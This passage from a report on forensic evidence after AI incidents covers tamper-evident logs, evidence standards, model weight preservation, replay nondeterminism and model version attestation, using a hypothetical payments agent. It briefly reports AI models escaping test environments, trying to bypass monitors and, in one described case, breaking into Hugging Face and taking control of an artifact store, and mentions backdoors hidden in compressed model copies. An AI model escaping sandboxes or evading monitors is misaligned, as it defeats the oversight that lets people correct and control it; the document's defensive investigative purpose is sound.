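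Checking a digital signature shows which key was used to sign a file, but not whether the key was stolen. The key's rightful owner can also sign an altered file at any time and backdate it. If a developer signs its own logs, the signatures therefore protect it well against forgeries by outsiders, but they give outsiders no protection if the developer alters the logs itself.

Trusted timestamps deal with the false date. Haber and Stornetta introduced practical ways to make backdating difficult, according to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026). A standard method comes from Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*:

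1. The developer computes the hash of a file and sends it to a timestamping authority, optionally with a large random number.
2. The authority adds the time from a reliable clock and a serial number, and signs the result with a key that it uses only for timestamps.
3. The developer checks the signature and the hash in the reply. If the random number is there too, the reply is fresh and not a copy of an old one.

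The timestamping authority never receives the file, so confidential logs stay confidential. Its signature proves that the file existed before the stated time, but the file could be years older, or somebody could have forged it a minute earlier. A developer could also timestamp two versions of a log and later produce only the more convenient one. The standard also allows an organisation to run its own timestamping authority for internal use, which would do little to reassure a regulator.

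A developer can meet these objections by regularly sending one hash of its logs to a named outsider, such as an auditor or a law firm, who keeps every hash received. If the developer later produces a different version of the logs, its hash won't match the one the outsider holds. Keeping the hashes in-house gives weaker protection, however well the company designs the system. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that people who rely on a company's own tamper-evident log still have to trust the company.

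### Hash chains

A busy log grows all the time, so the developer needs a way to protect many entries with one value. In a hash chain, each new value depends on the previous value as well as the new entry:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The table shows a chain of three entries before and after someone alters the second. The hashes are made up, and are only four characters long so that they are easy to read.

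| Entry | Original h(i) | h(i) after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads an invoice for £400 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Agent orders a payment of £4,000 (changed to £400) | a93b | 05d2 |
| 3. Bank confirms the order | 4f60 | e8b7 |

The third value also changes, even though nobody touched the third entry, because the computer calculates it from the second value. In a log of a million entries, every value from the second onwards would change. An auditor who holds only the last original value, 4f60, can therefore tell that somebody has altered an earlier entry.

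Without an outside copy of its latest value, a hash chain gives little protection against an insider, who can change an entry and recompute everything after it in moments. The insider could also delete the last few entries, and the shorter chain would still be valid. If the developer sends the latest value to an outside auditor every hour, an insider can secretly rewrite only the entries made since the last value was sent. The hourly values also help investigators narrow down where a change happened, but investigators need access records to find out who made it. Because a chain doesn't prevent changes, developers may combine it with write-once storage, which blocks them until a set date.

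### Merkle trees

An auditor needs all the later entries to check an early entry against a hash chain's last value, and those entries may contain thousands of other customers' conversations. A Merkle tree lets the developer prove that one entry is in the log without disclosing the others.

The developer hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one value, the root, remains. Each round halves the number of values, so a million entries take 20 rounds (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). To prove that one entry belongs to the set, the developer supplies the other hash in its pair for each round, which is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

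*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example of a log with seven entries, in which three hashes are enough to prove that the fourth entry belongs. The auditor hashes the fourth entry and combines the result with the hash of the third. The auditor then combines that with the supplied hash for entries 1 and 2, and combines the result with the supplied hash for entries 5 to 7 to get the root. If this matches the root that the auditor already holds, the fourth entry was in the log when the developer computed that root.

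An outsider can still work out a very short entry from its hash. If the entry might be "approved" or "refused", they can hash both words and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

The same structure lets the developer prove that a log has only grown since an earlier root, and that nobody has rewritten the old part. For a million entries, the proof takes at most 21 hashes.

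Laurie and colleagues designed their system for public logs of the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. They warn that a dishonest operator can defeat the checks by showing different versions of the log to different people. A developer could likewise give one root to a regulator and another to a customer, and neither would notice unless they compared roots.

Some designers publish the hashes on a blockchain, a database that many parties hold jointly, so that everyone sees the same values. Guttman and colleagues think the overhead is too large for most evidence units. For a single developer, sending one root hash an hour to an independent auditor probably gives most of the protection with much less overhead.

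### The general standards

The best-known rules on digital evidence deal mainly with the conduct of the people who handle it. The *ACPO Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence* (Williams, 2012), from the former Association of Chief Police Officers (ACPO), sets out four principles for police in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

1. Police and their agents should not change data that a court may later rely on.
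2. Anyone who has to access the original data must be competent to do so, and able to explain in court why they did it and what effect it had.
3. Investigators must keep a record of everything they do to the evidence, so that an independent person can examine the process and get the same result.
4. The person in charge of the investigation is responsible for compliance with the law and these principles.

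When a change can't be avoided, the second and third principles call for a competent person to make it and record it. Williams expects such changes with data on remote systems, which investigators may have to open directly because they can't copy the whole system first. Most of an AI developer's evidence is of this kind. An engineer who copies the memory of a running server should write down each command, its time and its likely side effects, so that another examiner can separate the engineer's traces from those of the incident.

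ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), the international standard usually cited as ISO/IEC 27037, has four requirements for handling evidence. An outsider must be able to review what the handlers did (auditability), and the handlers must be able to defend their choice of method (justifiability). Repeating the work must give the same result with the same tools and conditions (repeatability) and with different ones (reproducibility).

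NIST IR 8387, a guide by Guttman and colleagues, is more practical. It recommends hashing evidence early, storing the hashes separately, and using individual logins, access logs and an off-site backup. If nobody has made a hash, it recommends putting an early copy on a physical disk, storing the disk in the evidence unit and documenting every transfer.

The British principles have hardly changed in over a decade, and Horsman's *ACPO principles for digital evidence* asks whether they are still wholly valid. A national police standards board reviewed the ACPO (2012) guide in March 2021 and judged it still current. The third principle, under which an independent examiner should be able to repeat the work and get the same result, is the hardest to apply to AI because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun note, a model may behave differently on a rerun. It still works for stored records, since two experts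 who search the same log for payments over £1,000 should find the same ones.

### How courts treat gaps in custody

A gap in the chain of custody is a period for which nobody can show who had the evidence or what happened to it. NIST warns that a compromised chain of custody may make an item and anything examiners took from it inadmissible. The outcome depends on the jurisdiction, and ISO/IEC leaves admissibility and weight to national law. American courts often admit the evidence anyway and let the jury decide how far to trust it. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the US Supreme Court repeated a lower court's statement that gaps normally affect the weight of evidence rather than its admissibility. In Britain, according to Williams, the prosecution must show that the evidence is "no more and no less" than when police first took possession of it.

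Hashes can make some gaps in the custody record much less damaging. Suppose nobody signed for the drive of payment logs between Friday and Monday, but an auditor has held its hash since Thursday. If the drive has the same hash on Monday, nobody changed the logs over the weekend, although somebody may have read or copied them. The hash can't show whether the logs changed before Thursday. If an engineer had them for a day before anyone hashed them, the court has to decide how far to trust the engineer's account of that day, unless another record, such as the bank's list of payments, supports it.

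## What to capture first after an AI incident

A custody record protects evidence only after someone collects it. Some traces of an AI incident last for minutes and others for years, so responders need to rank them in advance by how quickly they disappear and collect the shortest-lived first. Investigators call this ranking an order of volatility.

### The order for an ordinary computer

Brezinski and Killalea rank the evidence on a typical computer from the shortest-lived to the longest-lived:

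1. the processor's registers and cache, which hold the values it is working on at that instant
2. memory, including the lists of running programs and network routes
3. temporary files
4. the disk
5. logs and monitoring data on other machines
6. the physical equipment and the layout of the network
7. archive media, such as backup tapes

This order is an example, and responders should work out the right one for each system. They should collect evidence before analyzing it, because memory keeps changing while somebody reads the disk. They should run their copying tools from read-only media, since an intruder may have tampered with the programs on the machine. Several people can work on different machines at once, but the work on any one machine should go step by step.

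Brezinski and Killalea also recommend recording how far each machine's clock is from UTC. This is important for an AI agent because its actions leave traces on many machines. If a payment server's clock runs two minutes slow, its log may show a payment going out before the agent read the invoice.

### Nine layers of an AI system

In August 2026, Dehghantanha and Homayoun proposed an equivalent order for AI systems that follows the stages of running and training a model rather than types of storage. The table lists their nine layers with rough lifetimes. Accelerators are the specialised processors that run the model.

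| Layer | What it holds | How long it lasts | Can responders capture it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory | Intermediate results of the model's calculations | Often less than one request | Hardly, unless engineers prepared for it beforehand |
| 2. Assembled context | The full text the model received, including instructions and retrieved passages | One request | Only if software was saving it |
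| 3. Traffic in transit | Requests, replies and tool calls on their way between programs | Moments | Only if network capture was running |
| 4. Host memory | The working state of the serving software and the agent program | Until the program or machine stops | Yes, but few tools can interpret it |
| 5. Serving logs | Requests, responses and routing decisions | Until scheduled deletion | Yes, if logging was on |
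| 6. Document store | The documents the agent can search, and their index | Until the next edit | Yes, but usually only in its present state |
| 7. Agent traces and memory | Saved records of the agent's actions, and notes it keeps between tasks | Depends on the software | Yes, if the software recorded them |
| 8. Weights and checkpoints | The model's learned numbers | Months or years | Yes, for whoever holds them |
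| 9. Training data and history | The data and process that produced the model | Years | Yes, but usually only for the original developer |

One part of the accelerator layer, the key-value cache, lasts longer than a request. It stores a model's calculations for text it has already processed so that the model can reuse them. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation, the company keeps these entries in memory for five minutes by default, or an hour if the customer pays more, and then promptly deletes them. OpenAI's documentation gives a minimum of 30 minutes or 12 hours for its newer models. Reusing an entry can extend its life.

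A surviving cache might reveal text that nobody logged. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025), a paper on privacy attacks, explains that cache entries correspond directly to pieces of the user's text, so an attacker who also has the model's weights may be able to reconstruct the prompt. An investigator could in principle do the same. But a bill-paying agent reuses its standing instructions all day, which keeps them in the cache, while the text of an invoice expires soon after the agent has dealt with it. The cache would therefore mostly preserve text the developer already has on file. Saving the assembled text when it is created is much easier than reconstructing it from the cache.

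Host memory is more promising. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* describes copying the memory of computers during live chats with locally run models, using two standard forensic tools, LiME for Linux and WinPmem for Windows. But a hosted model runs on many machines at once, so responders first have to find the ones that handled the request. Even then, existing tools may not be able to fully interpret the copied memory.

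The nine layers are only a starting point, because a developer's own settings can change the order. The developer in the payments example keeps logs for 30 days, but its staff may edit the document store several times a day. That developer should copy the store before the logs, even though Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the logs as more volatile. A developer can prepare by writing down how long each kind of record actually lasts on each of its systems.

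### Who can reach the evidence

The company that first notices an incident often can't reach the evidence that would best explain it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access:

- White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the process that produced the model. A developer examining its own model normally has this.
- Grey-box access covers the logs, instructions, document store and agent traces, but not the model's internals. It is typical of a company that builds a product on another company's model, and they consider it the most common position in practice.
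- Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs, timing and other behaviour visible from outside. A regulator often starts here.

Short-lived evidence is available only if somebody was already recording it. The weights and training data last for years, but the model's provider usually holds them, and outsiders need its cooperation to examine them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this the "volatility reachability inversion".

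They illustrate this with their hypothetical financial assistant. The provider links the assistant's behaviour to corrupted training examples, which they count as a high-confidence finding. The firm that deployed the assistant reaches medium confidence by showing that the suspicious document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour and that the recorded permission checks ran as configured. The regulator has low confidence because it can demonstrate a pattern of harmful behaviour but can't tell whether the pattern came from the model or its inputs.

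Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that access in practice is less clear-cut than these levels suggest. An investigator may have the weights but not the training data. In the payments example, the developer has white-box access to its own model but only an outsider's access at the bank. If it had built the agent on another company's model, it would need to contact that company on the first day, because the company could replace the model at any time. Outsiders currently lack model version attestation, a verifiable link between the behaviour they saw and the exact model that produced it.

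### Evidence from the rest of the system's life

The nine layers cover the running system and the model's origins, but leave out much of the ordinary paperwork around them. In November 2026, Staeves and colleagues published a broader catalogue that sorts evidence by the stage of the system's life it comes from. They also assessed whether existing forensic methods can answer the questions each stage raises. The table gives a selection.

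| Stage | Examples of evidence | Example question | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and quality assurance | Policies, test and audit results, user feedback, version history | When did the abnormal behaviour start? | Established |
| Data acquisition | Raw data, access logs, purchase records | Where did the data come from? | Established |
| Data preparation | Prepared data, processing programs, labelling records | Did somebody alter the data? | Mostly need adapting |
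| Model development | Weights, checkpoints, training settings | What can the model do, and what is it for? | New ones needed |
| Model integration | Code for input checks, tools and output filters | What role does the AI play in a piece of malware? | New ones needed |
| Deployment | Packaged software, deployment programs, hosting contracts | Did somebody replace the model during deployment? | Established |
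| Use | Inputs, outputs, reasoning, tool traces, billing records | What did the AI do? | Established |
| Use | The same records | Which user input led to the action? | New ones needed |

In the payments case, investigators can use ordinary methods to establish what the agent paid, when it started and whether somebody swapped the model. It is much harder to prove that a particular invoice caused a particular payment. Engineers could run the agent many times with and without the invoice and compare the results. That might be enough to guide a repair, but it would be easier to challenge in court than the other findings.

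Staeves and colleagues recommend starting with the governance records, which need no AI-specific techniques and often help date events. These records would be especially useful here because the request logs for days 1 to 15 are gone. A customer's complaint on day 4, or a test that the agent passed on day 2 and failed on day 6, would narrow down when the trouble began.

The two proposals differ on how much investigators can learn from the model itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the weights and training data are often the most useful evidence of a cause, although they warn that the techniques for examining them give indications rather than proof. Staeves and colleagues treat the model as a last resort because no reliable method exists for analysing it. With present techniques, the second view seems closer to the truth, and the "high confidence" in the hypothetical case seems overstated.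 A developer should still keep the weights, since better methods may arrive before the case ends.

Nobody has yet tested either proposal across multiple real cases. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow a first scaffold, not a validated standard. Staeves and colleagues built their catalogue from published literature and tried it on one investigation, the US National Transportation Safety Board's inquiry into a crash of an Uber self-driving car. They found a place in it for the 30 AI-related items in the public file. That is a reasonable check, but the catalogue may not work as well for a cloud agent with a payment tool, which is very different from a car with a safety driver.

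### A first-day checklist for the payments case

Suppose a customer reports the unauthorised payments at 13:00 UTC on day 45. The engineer on call should be able to declare an incident without waiting for a manager, because a false alarm would take up only part of an afternoon.

The engineer then hands over to an incident lead, who decides what to stop and when to restore it. A. Shah, the security engineer from the custody record, collects the evidence, and L. Brandt in the legal department issues the legal hold. Somebody else should repair the agent, because a person responsible for both collecting evidence and making repairs will be under pressure to do the repair first.

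| When | What to do | Who | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 15 minutes | Save the agent's permission settings, then withdraw its permission to pay, leaving its programs running | On-call engineer | Further unauthorised payments |
| First 15 minutes | Suspend deletion of logs and agent traces | On-call engineer; Brandt confirms in writing | The oldest surviving logs |
| First 15 minutes | Block model updates, restarts and the automatic return of rented machines | On-call engineer | Everything in the memory of a machine that stops |
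| First 2 hours | Copy the memory of machines that handled a recent unauthorised payment | Shah | The working state of the latest runs |
| First 2 hours | Copy the document store and the agent's memory | Shah | A false entry that an edit could remove |
| First 2 hours | Export and hash the logs; record the live model version, instructions, settings and tools | Shah | Proof that nobody changed them in the meantime |
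| First day | Secure the weights of all three model versions | Shah | An old version, if a clean-up job deletes it |
| First day | Ask the bank and cloud provider to keep their records; write down what each witness saw | Brandt | Outside records and fresh memories |
| Next few days | Collect training data, test results, complaints and deployment history | Incident lead | Usually little, once the hold covers them |

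Brezinski and Killalea also tell responders to cut off outside sources of change before collecting evidence. The engineer saves the permission settings first because a weak permission check is one possible cause, and changing the settings could erase the evidence of it.

Copying memory makes sense only if it may still hold something relevant. The first payment happened 45 days ago, so no trace of it will remain in memory. If the agent made an unauthorised payment this morning and its machine is still running, the copy may be valuable. If every machine has restarted since the last unauthorised payment, Shah should go straight to the document store. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend starting with the most volatile evidence that is still reachable.

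How much the team loses by waiting an hour depends on how the system deletes logs. The surviving logs cover 30 days, or 720 hours. If the system deletes them continuously, an hour's delay destroys only 1/720 of them, but always the oldest hour, which is the closest to the first payment. If the system instead deletes a whole day's logs at midnight, the team loses nothing by waiting from 13:00 until 23:00, but loses all of day 16 by waiting until 00:30. The engineer therefore needs to find out when the next deletion runs.

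Few people could do all of this correctly from memory while customers are losing money. Brezinski and Killalea advise testing procedures in advance and automating them where possible. A developer could prepare a single command that pauses all deletions, updates and restarts for a chosen agent, and practise using it on an ordinary working day.

### Which alerts should trigger a full capture

No large developer could follow this checklist after every alert. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had taken problematic steps, such as escaping test environments or trying to bypass monitors. The figure came from unnamed sources and included failed attempts. Some incidents arose in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most were not known to have caused harm outside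 the companies.

If a full capture needed one terabyte of storage and two hours of an engineer's time, capturing 20,000 incidents would need 20,000 terabytes and 40,000 hours, or about 20 engineers working for a year. Most of that effort would go into events that harmed nobody.

An obvious way to decide what to capture first is to sort alerts by severity. OpenAI does this with an AI system that monitors its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the system had checked tens of millions of agent runs in five months, and about 1,000 conversations had triggered a moderate alert. None of the real conversations reached the highest level. A small team could preserve the evidence for every moderate alert, since there were about seven a day and many came from deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but this is only a modest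 test of its accuracy because employees can report only what they notice.

Severity tiers work only if someone recognises a serious event in time. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool had detected agents scanning the internal network on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a test in which agents were exchanging messages through a software store called Artifactory. On-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July, after the store had failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and preserved its storage.

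The decision on 27 June was whether to stop the test, which can be difficult. The threshold for preserving evidence should be much lower, because copying a transcript and suspending its deletion don't interrupt anyone's work. A developer could save the transcript and deployment record after any credible alert, add copies of memory and the document store if an agent got past a restriction, and follow the full checklist if there was harm outside the company.

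OpenAI has since tightened its rules. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and if the responders can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI was still working out the severity levels when it published the report in August. Even if everyone meets these targets, an hour may pass between detection and the pause. By then the first three of the nine layers may be gone, unless software was already recording them.

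Continuous recording avoids this problem for the assembled context and the tool calls, and it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. It may also need less storage than expected. If a transcript takes up five megabytes, ten million of them need 50 terabytes, the same as 25 copies of the trillion-parameter model. Accelerator memory is far too large and changes too quickly to record this way.

Privacy is a stronger objection than cost. Transcripts may contain customers' contracts, bank details and medical questions, and a permanent store of them would attract thieves. Brezinski and Killalea advise against collecting material that responders don't normally have reason to access, unless there are sufficient signs of a real incident. That favours capturing data in tiers, with the most intrusive kinds reserved for when such signs appear, and strictly limiting who can read the routine recordings.

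A developer needs both severity tiers and routine recordings. Severity tiers can direct engineers to the few cases that justify copying memory, but they would have preserved nothing in the payments case, because nobody raised an alert for 45 days. Only routine recordings kept for longer than that could have shown how the first payment happened.

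## Preserving model weights and the deployed version of the system

A transcript may show that the bill-paying agent sent £4,000 to the wrong supplier. To find out whether a model update made that more likely, investigators need to run the old and new versions on the same invoice. They can do this only if the developer still has both sets of weights and knows how it configured the system around them.

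### Saving the weights

Shah, the security engineer, starts with the deployment record, which should show when each of the three model versions went live. There may be more than three files to save, because developers often try a new version on a small share of traffic first, and many serve a compressed copy that stores the model's numbers in fewer bits. If customers used the compressed copy, Shah has to save it as well as the original. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, cites research in which attackers hid harmful behaviour that appeared only in the compressed copy, with a success rate of 88.7%.

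For each file on the list, Shah then does the following:

1. Suspend every job that could delete or overwrite the file, and lock its storage. A label such as "latest" is no protection, because it will point to a different file after the next update.
2. Hash the file in chunks.
3. List the hashes in a manifest and sign it.
4. Copy the file to separate storage that few people can open, and check the copy against the manifest.
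5. Record every later access in the custody record, including failed attempts.

The weights of the trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes (TB). One program reading 1 gigabyte (GB) per second needs about 33 minutes to hash them. Extra machines can't speed up an ordinary SHA-256 hash, because the program has to work through the file in order. If Shah divides the file into 2,000 chunks of 1 GB, 32 readers can hash them in parallel in about a minute, provided the storage can supply 32 GB per second. The 2,000 hashes take up 64 kilobytes. The manifest also has to state the size and order of the chunks so that others can repeat the calculation.

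A standard format for such manifests already exists. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of file hashes under a single signature. The list can cover the weights, the configuration files and the tokeniser, which splits text into the tokens that the model reads. NVIDIA signs model versions in this format, and IBM signs its Granite models with the same software.

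A signature made on the day of release is much more useful than one made on the day the incident is discovered, because it shows what the files contained before anyone had a reason to change them. A trusted timestamp makes this evidence stronger.

Saving the full training state takes far more space than saving the weights alone. According to *Take a Break* (Mazzie, 2026), a training checkpoint also holds the state of the random number generator and of the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights. MLCommons, an industry group that runs computing benchmarks, puts the checkpoint of a one-trillion-parameter model at 15 TB, of which 13.2 TB is optimizer state. Another MLCommons page gives 18 TB. By these figures, the full state is seven to nine times as large as the weights.

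Investigators can run the model without the optimizer state, but they need it to resume training from an earlier point, for example to see whether a suspect batch of data causes the behaviour. No developer could keep every training checkpoint, since MLCommons estimates that a cluster of 100,000 processors should save one every 1.5 minutes, which adds up to over 14,000 TB a day. In the payments case, it seems enough to keep the weights of everything that served customers, plus any full checkpoints that still exist from the training between those versions.

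### What else to freeze

The same weights could run a harmless writing assistant or an agent with access to a bank account. The table lists the other parts that shape what the agent does.

| Part of the system | What to save | How it could explain the payments |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The exact text, with the dates of changes | Somebody removed the rule about approval for new suppliers |
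| Sampling settings | The degree of randomness, and the random seed if the software records it | More randomness made unlikely actions more frequent |
| Serving code | Program versions, number format and processor type | An update cut off the end of long invoices |
| Routing rules | Which requests went to which model | Busy periods sent some customers to a weaker model |
| Safety filters | Filter versions and thresholds, and the weights of any filter that is itself a model | A filter stopped checking payment orders |
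| Tool permissions | Payment limits and the access rights of the agent's accounts | The payment program accepted orders without approval |
| Retrieved documents | The document store and its index, and the passages used in each run | A false entry changed a supplier's bank details |
| Agent memory | Notes the agent kept between tasks | An old note marked the supplier as approved |

Freezing these on day 45 preserves their state on that day, which may differ from their state on day 1. Engineers usually keep the code and instructions in version control, so Shah can recover the text that was live on day 1. The document store and the agent's memory often have no such history, and the best evidence of their earlier state may be a backup or the passages that the software saved with each run.

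Staeves and colleagues note that deployment settings often contain passwords and access keys. The keys help show which outside services the agent could reach and who was responsible for them. Shah should record which accounts the keys belonged to and have somebody replace the keys, because an evidence archive containing working bank credentials would itself be dangerous.

### Why a replay can still differ

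Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe one step of an agent with a formula, which in simplified form is:

output = D(P(S), R)

S is everything available to the agent at that moment, including its instructions, documents and tools. P(S) is the set of probabilities the model gives each possible next token. D is the procedure that picks tokens, and R is the state of the random number generator. If all of these are fixed, along with the weights and the way the computer does its arithmetic, the output is always the same.

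Developers rarely fix everything that determines a model's output. The procedure that chooses each token usually draws at random, and the logs may not include the random seed needed to repeat the draw. Engineers can turn the randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the procedure always choose the most likely token. But the output can still vary, because computers round their results, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

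The order changes because servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor divides up the sums. An answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used software that always adds in the same order, all 1,000 answers were the same.

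Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how batching affects a small model's output, token by token. When they ran texts in a batch of 32 instead of alone, the most likely token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the model's top two candidates were almost tied. In another test with the same number of steps, they counted 320 changes with bfloat16 (a common 16-bit number format), 45 with the more precise float16, and none with 32-bit numbers.

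Such small rates add up over a long answer. On a set of school maths problems, 53.8% of a model's answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. The models were tiny by current standards, so the exact percentages may not apply to a trillion-parameter model, though earlier work on larger models reported rates of 0.3% to 1.3% per step.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that the variation could disappear by accident. One model gave perfectly repeatable results with texts of 512 tokens, but its results varied again at 384. An engineer who tests repeatability at only one length could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

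Replaying a 16-bit run with 32-bit numbers would make the replay more stable, but could also make it less faithful to the original. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that outputs differ between number formats even with *greedy decoding*, which means always taking the likeliest token. The hardware matters too, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found differences across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size.

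Developers can remove much of this variation with software that makes outputs repeatable, but the system runs more slowly. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with such software. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for LMSYS's version, which also lets engineers set a random seed for each request. Switching to this software after an incident is of limited use, because the original run didn't use it. For an agent that can move money, it may be worth running the slower software all the time.

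### Learning from repeated runs

A one-token difference can lead an agent to take a different action. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. They found that repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and that results varied even at temperature zero. One agent solved 34.4% of its tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

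Other tests show the same pattern. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent passed 15 scenarios in all five identical runs, failed one in all five and had mixed results on 16. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expenses task in one run and 0.10 in another. A single replay of the payments agent is therefore weak evidence, whether or not it repeats the bad payment.

Investigators can't let the replayed agent make real payments. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes record-and-replay, in which software saves every outside response during the original run and supplies those responses during the replay. If investigators also reuse the model's recorded outputs, they can check exactly how the surrounding programs behaved, including the payment program's permission check. If they let the model generate new outputs, it may make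 a request that has no saved response. They then need a simulated bank to answer it, and should say in their report that they used one.

Suppose investigators suspect that a sentence in an invoice led an agent to make an unauthorised payment. They run the agent 200 times with the sentence and 200 times without it, keeping everything else the same. The agent makes an unauthorised payment in 12 of the runs with the sentence and in none of the others. The estimated rate with the sentence is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.5% to 10%. The rate without it is probably below 1.5%, because an event that never happens in n runs probably has a rate below 3/n. The sentence almost certainly makes the payment more likely in the test system. This is good evidence that the sentence contributed to the original payment, but it can't prove that the agent would have behaved correctly without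 it on that occasion.

Rare failures take far more runs to reproduce. If the agent goes wrong once in 10,000 invoices, investigators have only a 2% chance of seeing the failure in 200 runs, and would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. An agent with that failure rate would still go wrong about ten times in 100,000 invoices, so failing to reproduce the harm in a few hundred runs doesn't rule out the model as the cause.

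The confidence interval covers only sampling error, so investigators should separately list any differences between the replay and the original system, such as a document store from the wrong day or a different type of processor. They can run the same test on each of the three model versions, but should change only one part of the system at a time.

### Proving which version was running

The developer can look up which model version handled a payment, but a regulator usually has to take the developer's word for it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun compare this with an ordinary investigation, in which the examiner has a stable copy of the disk to go back to. Model version attestation would give outsiders something similar by verifiably linking the payment to the model version that handled it. The attestation would carry a timestamp and cover the settings, retrieved documents and serving conditions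 as well as the model.

Sharif's proposal is one possible design for such a link. The developer signs a hash of the training data, then a hash of the weights, and then a deployment record that ties a new signing key to those weights. That key signs every output, together with the time, a sequence number, and hashes of the request and the weights. An auditor could use the signatures to trace a payment order back to the weights. This may require an old key, since the proposal calls for replacing these signing keys at least monthly and archiving the retired ones. Sharif published the proposal as an individual draft, not a standard, and it expired in October 2026.

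With signatures alone, a dishonest developer could run one model and sign the hash of another. Secure hardware makes this much harder because it runs programs in a protected area and holds a signing key that the machine's operator can't read. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which the hardware hashes the weights once at startup and signs a record linking the model, the input and the output. The regulator then has to trust the hardware and the program inside it, but not the developer's account of which weights were running.

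*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signed receipts that tie a request to its output, but states that they don't prove which weights the provider used or whether the provider added hidden instructions.

To see what customers can get today, Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the services of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Method | What it can show | Main gap | Availability |
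|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model files | Who published the files, and that nobody has changed them | Whether those files produced a given output | In use, for example at NVIDIA and IBM |
| Signed request-and-output receipts | That the signer linked this request to this output | Weights and hidden instructions | Prototype |
| Signed reasoning | To the provider, that its own model wrote the reasoning | Outsiders can't use it to verify the exact model | Anthropic and Google |
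| Hardware attestation of the running system | Which software and weights ran in the protected area | Documents and tools outside that area | Cloud providers sell the secure machines, but none of the four offers this through its model service |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | Which weights and input produced the output | Whether the output was right or authorised | None of the four |

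Model signing works now, but it covers only the files, and customers cannot yet buy full model version attestation. Ansari expects hardware attestation of model services to be feasible in about two to three years, and puts certificates for each output in a category that needs roughly five to ten years of research.

A developer can do part of this on its own by storing the manifest's hash and the version numbers of the settings and documents with every transcript, and by regularly sending an outside auditor a hash of these records. A false entry would then be risky for the developer, because a regulator might later ask to test the preserved weights.

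### Whether to keep a model that caused harm

Someone could use a preserved copy of a harmful model to cause the same harm again. Sharif lists theft among the main threats to model weights, and 2 TB of weights fits on one portable drive. A thief could run the model without the developer's filters and make any number of copies. Weights may also contain personal data, since models can memorise parts of their training material.

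Deleting the weights also has a drawback, because nobody can then test what the model would have done with a different invoice, or apply a better analysis method developed two years later. Logs can show only what the model did. This mainly affects outsiders, since the developer may have finished its own tests and be content to delete the model. Its report would then be the only account of what the weights showed.

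Whether to keep the weights depends largely on how much danger the archived copy adds. The developer should keep the payments model, because it is probably no more dangerous than the version still serving customers and the fault may not lie in the weights. If the weights are already public, deleting the developer's copy protects nobody. The argument for deletion is strongest when the archive holds the only copy of a dangerous model, such as one the developer withdrew because it could help people carry out mass-casualty attacks. Even then, I would be wary of a rule that let the developer decide alone.

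 Such a developer has an obvious interest in the outcome.

A developer can keep the weights more safely in sealed storage, which means encrypting the archived copy, keeping it off the network and storing the key elsewhere. Shah should hash the weights before encrypting them, so that anyone who later opens the archive can check them against the original manifest. An outside auditor can hold a second encrypted copy without being able to run the model, which protects the evidence if the developer loses or deletes its own copy.

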